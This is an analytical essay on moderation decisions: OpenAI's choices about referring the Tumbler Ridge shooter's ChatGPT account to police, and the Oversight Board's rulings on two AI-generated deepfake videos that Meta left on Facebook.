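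A dozen people spent time on this case, more than most flagged items get, so inattention was not the problem. They may have lacked information. Police had visited the family home several times over mental health concerns, and Van Rootselaar had an account on Roblox, a gaming platform, linked to a simulated massacre in a shopping mall. She had also posted about mass shooters on other sites. OpenAI's staff may have known none of this, and the police did not know about the chats. The employees who wanted to warn the police also lacked the authority to do so and could only recommend it. That limit is not obviously a fault, because letting any employee report a customer to the police would create a different danger.

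The ban achieved little, because Van Rootselaar had a second account. OpenAI discovered it only after the police had named her, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*. The company had banned the first account without alerting anyone who could investigate her.

People who want a lower threshold for referring users to the police can point out that a missed attack is irreversible, while a mistaken referral usually is not. A threat may also be credible long before it is imminent, so a company that waits for signs of an attack in the next few days may have nothing to report until it is too late. The police can combine a worrying conversation with records that no company holds, which in this case included records of earlier visits to the house. Some of the people who read these chats also thought they were dangerous.

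OpenAI argues for restraint to protect people who would never have hurt anyone. It says over-enforcement can distress a young person and their family, for instance when police arrive unannounced, and raises privacy concerns. People also write violent fiction with chatbots, or describe frightening thoughts they have no wish to act on. If they expect to be reported to the police, some will stop talking about those thoughts, perhaps including a few whom a good answer would have encouraged to get help.

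Choosing a threshold for referral is hard because attackers are rare. In an invented example, staff review 10,000 accounts that a filter has flagged for violence, and five belong to people who will attack someone. Under a strict threshold, staff refer 100 accounts to the police, including two of the five. Under a looser one, they refer 2,000, including four. The police then hear about two more attackers, but also about 1,898 more people who will not attack anyone, and the share of referrals that concern an attacker falls from one in 50 to one in 500. Many people would accept those figures if an officer only checked existing records after a referral, but fewer would if armed police went to the person's door. The right threshold therefore depends partly on what the police do with a report, which OpenAI does not control.

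After the shooting, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, promised changes in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. She said the company would get better at detecting banned users who return, strengthen its protocols for contacting police and set up a direct contact with Canadian law enforcement. She also wrote that OpenAI would refer the 2025 account to police if it discovered the account today, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*.

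That last statement is puzzling, because OpenAI still describes the threshold in the letter as "an imminent and credible risk". If the wording is much the same but the outcome is different, the company must now be reading the words more broadly or counting other evidence. It also wrote the letter knowing what Van Rootselaar had done, which made it easy to say that it would have reported her. It is much harder to say how many other accounts OpenAI would report to the police under the same standard.

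In September 2026 the province of British Columbia sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the province also accuses the company of not making the reforms it promised. These are allegations, but they are a reason not to treat the letter as proof that the procedures have changed.

Hindsight affects any judgement of this case, because the public learned about the account through the shooting and knows almost nothing about the other accounts that OpenAI considered reporting. Perhaps most of their owners were harmless, in which case a strict threshold spared many people a police visit. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing how many accounts its staff consider for referral and how many they refer, but only the police could report how often a referral uncovered real danger.

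### Two manipulated videos on Facebook

On 17 September 2026 the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove two AI-generated videos that Meta had left on Facebook. One targeted a young Muslim woman in Europe who had given a television interview as a volunteer for menstrual health education. According to Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026), someone had altered the footage to show her introducing herself as newly appointed to an official health role, exercising, and giving dietary advice while eating junk food. The video belonged to a series of fakes mocking her, some of which drew tens of millions of views, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta ordered to remove deepfakes and improve AI security*.

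A user reported the video and appealed when it stayed up. Meta closed both the report and the appeal automatically, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*. No person reviewed either one, so the questions of what a reviewer saw and could do don't apply at this stage.

An automatic timer like those in two older cases may have closed the reports about the campaigner. The Oversight Board's *Image of gender based violence* (2024) describes a Facebook post that a user reported three times in February 2023. Meta automatically closed any report that nobody reviewed within 48 hours, and the post stayed up for nearly two years without a human moderator looking at it. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) records that Meta's system closed a report about a fake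 nude image of an Indian public figure after 48 hours, and later closed the appeal.

Meta automatically closes reports that moderators do not review in time, and someone at the company had to choose what happens to the reported posts. Leaving them up is a defensible default, because if posts were removed whenever a report went unanswered, anyone could silence an opponent by reporting her. The default is much harder to defend on appeal, which is supposed to correct the first decision. The Digital Services Act also forbids platforms to decide complaints solely by automated means, so an automatic closure would be difficult to reconcile with the law if the user who appealed lived in the European Union.

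Meta's own account suggests that a moderator would not have removed the video. When the company assessed the post in the case before the Board, it decided that the video broke no rule. Its bullying policy protects private adults from "unwanted manipulated imagery", but Meta did not read this as covering a fabrication of what someone had done. The automatic closures denied the user a review, but a reviewer who followed that reading would probably have left the video online. The Board disagreed with Meta and found that the video did break the bullying policy. It also proposed a broader definition that would more clearly cover deepfakes showing private individuals saying or doing things they never said or did.

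The other video falsely showed a Labour councillor in Scotland saying that refugees were welcome even if they raped women. According to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), she and another person reported the video, but Meta's systems did not prioritise it for human review, and nobody reviewed their appeals either. The two cases began in much the same way, but the councillor's is more useful for understanding judgement because the Board published in detail its disagreements with Meta and among its own members.

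Meta concluded that the video broke no rule and did not need a label saying AI had made it. The Board's majority called it hate speech because it accused refugees as a whole of serious crimes, while Meta thought it referred only to some refugees. A minority saw it as an attack on the councillor's supposed opinions and wanted a higher bar for removing political speech. If the video had not been hate speech, most members would have wanted a "High Risk AI" label, some a milder label, and others removal.

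These people had the whole file and far more time than any moderator, and they still disagreed. With five more minutes, a frontline moderator might have noticed that the sound did not quite match the councillor's lips, but she still would not have known whether a sentence about refugees who rape refers to all refugees. For a post like this, it is more useful to settle the rule and explain it.

Some of Meta's reasons had little to do with the meaning of the video. None of the organisations in its trusted partner programme had flagged the post as misinformation, and few people had engaged with it, according to TecnoAndroid's *Meta deve rimuovere il deepfake, l'Oversight Board ribalta la scelta*. Both reasons can disadvantage a local politician. She is less likely than a national figure to have an organisation watching out for her. The video and its album received about 5,000 views, which is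 few for Facebook but could include many of the people she represents. A queue ordered by engagement, like the one that Tonneau and colleagues simulated, would also put a post about someone in her position near the back.

The Board's decisions on the two videos bind Meta, but its wider recommendations do not. Meta has 60 days to respond to them (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). One recommendation is to give reported content priority for review if AI probably made it. Moderators would then see more videos like these, but they may still have to leave a similar fake of a private campaigner online unless Meta also accepts the broader definition of manipulated imagery.
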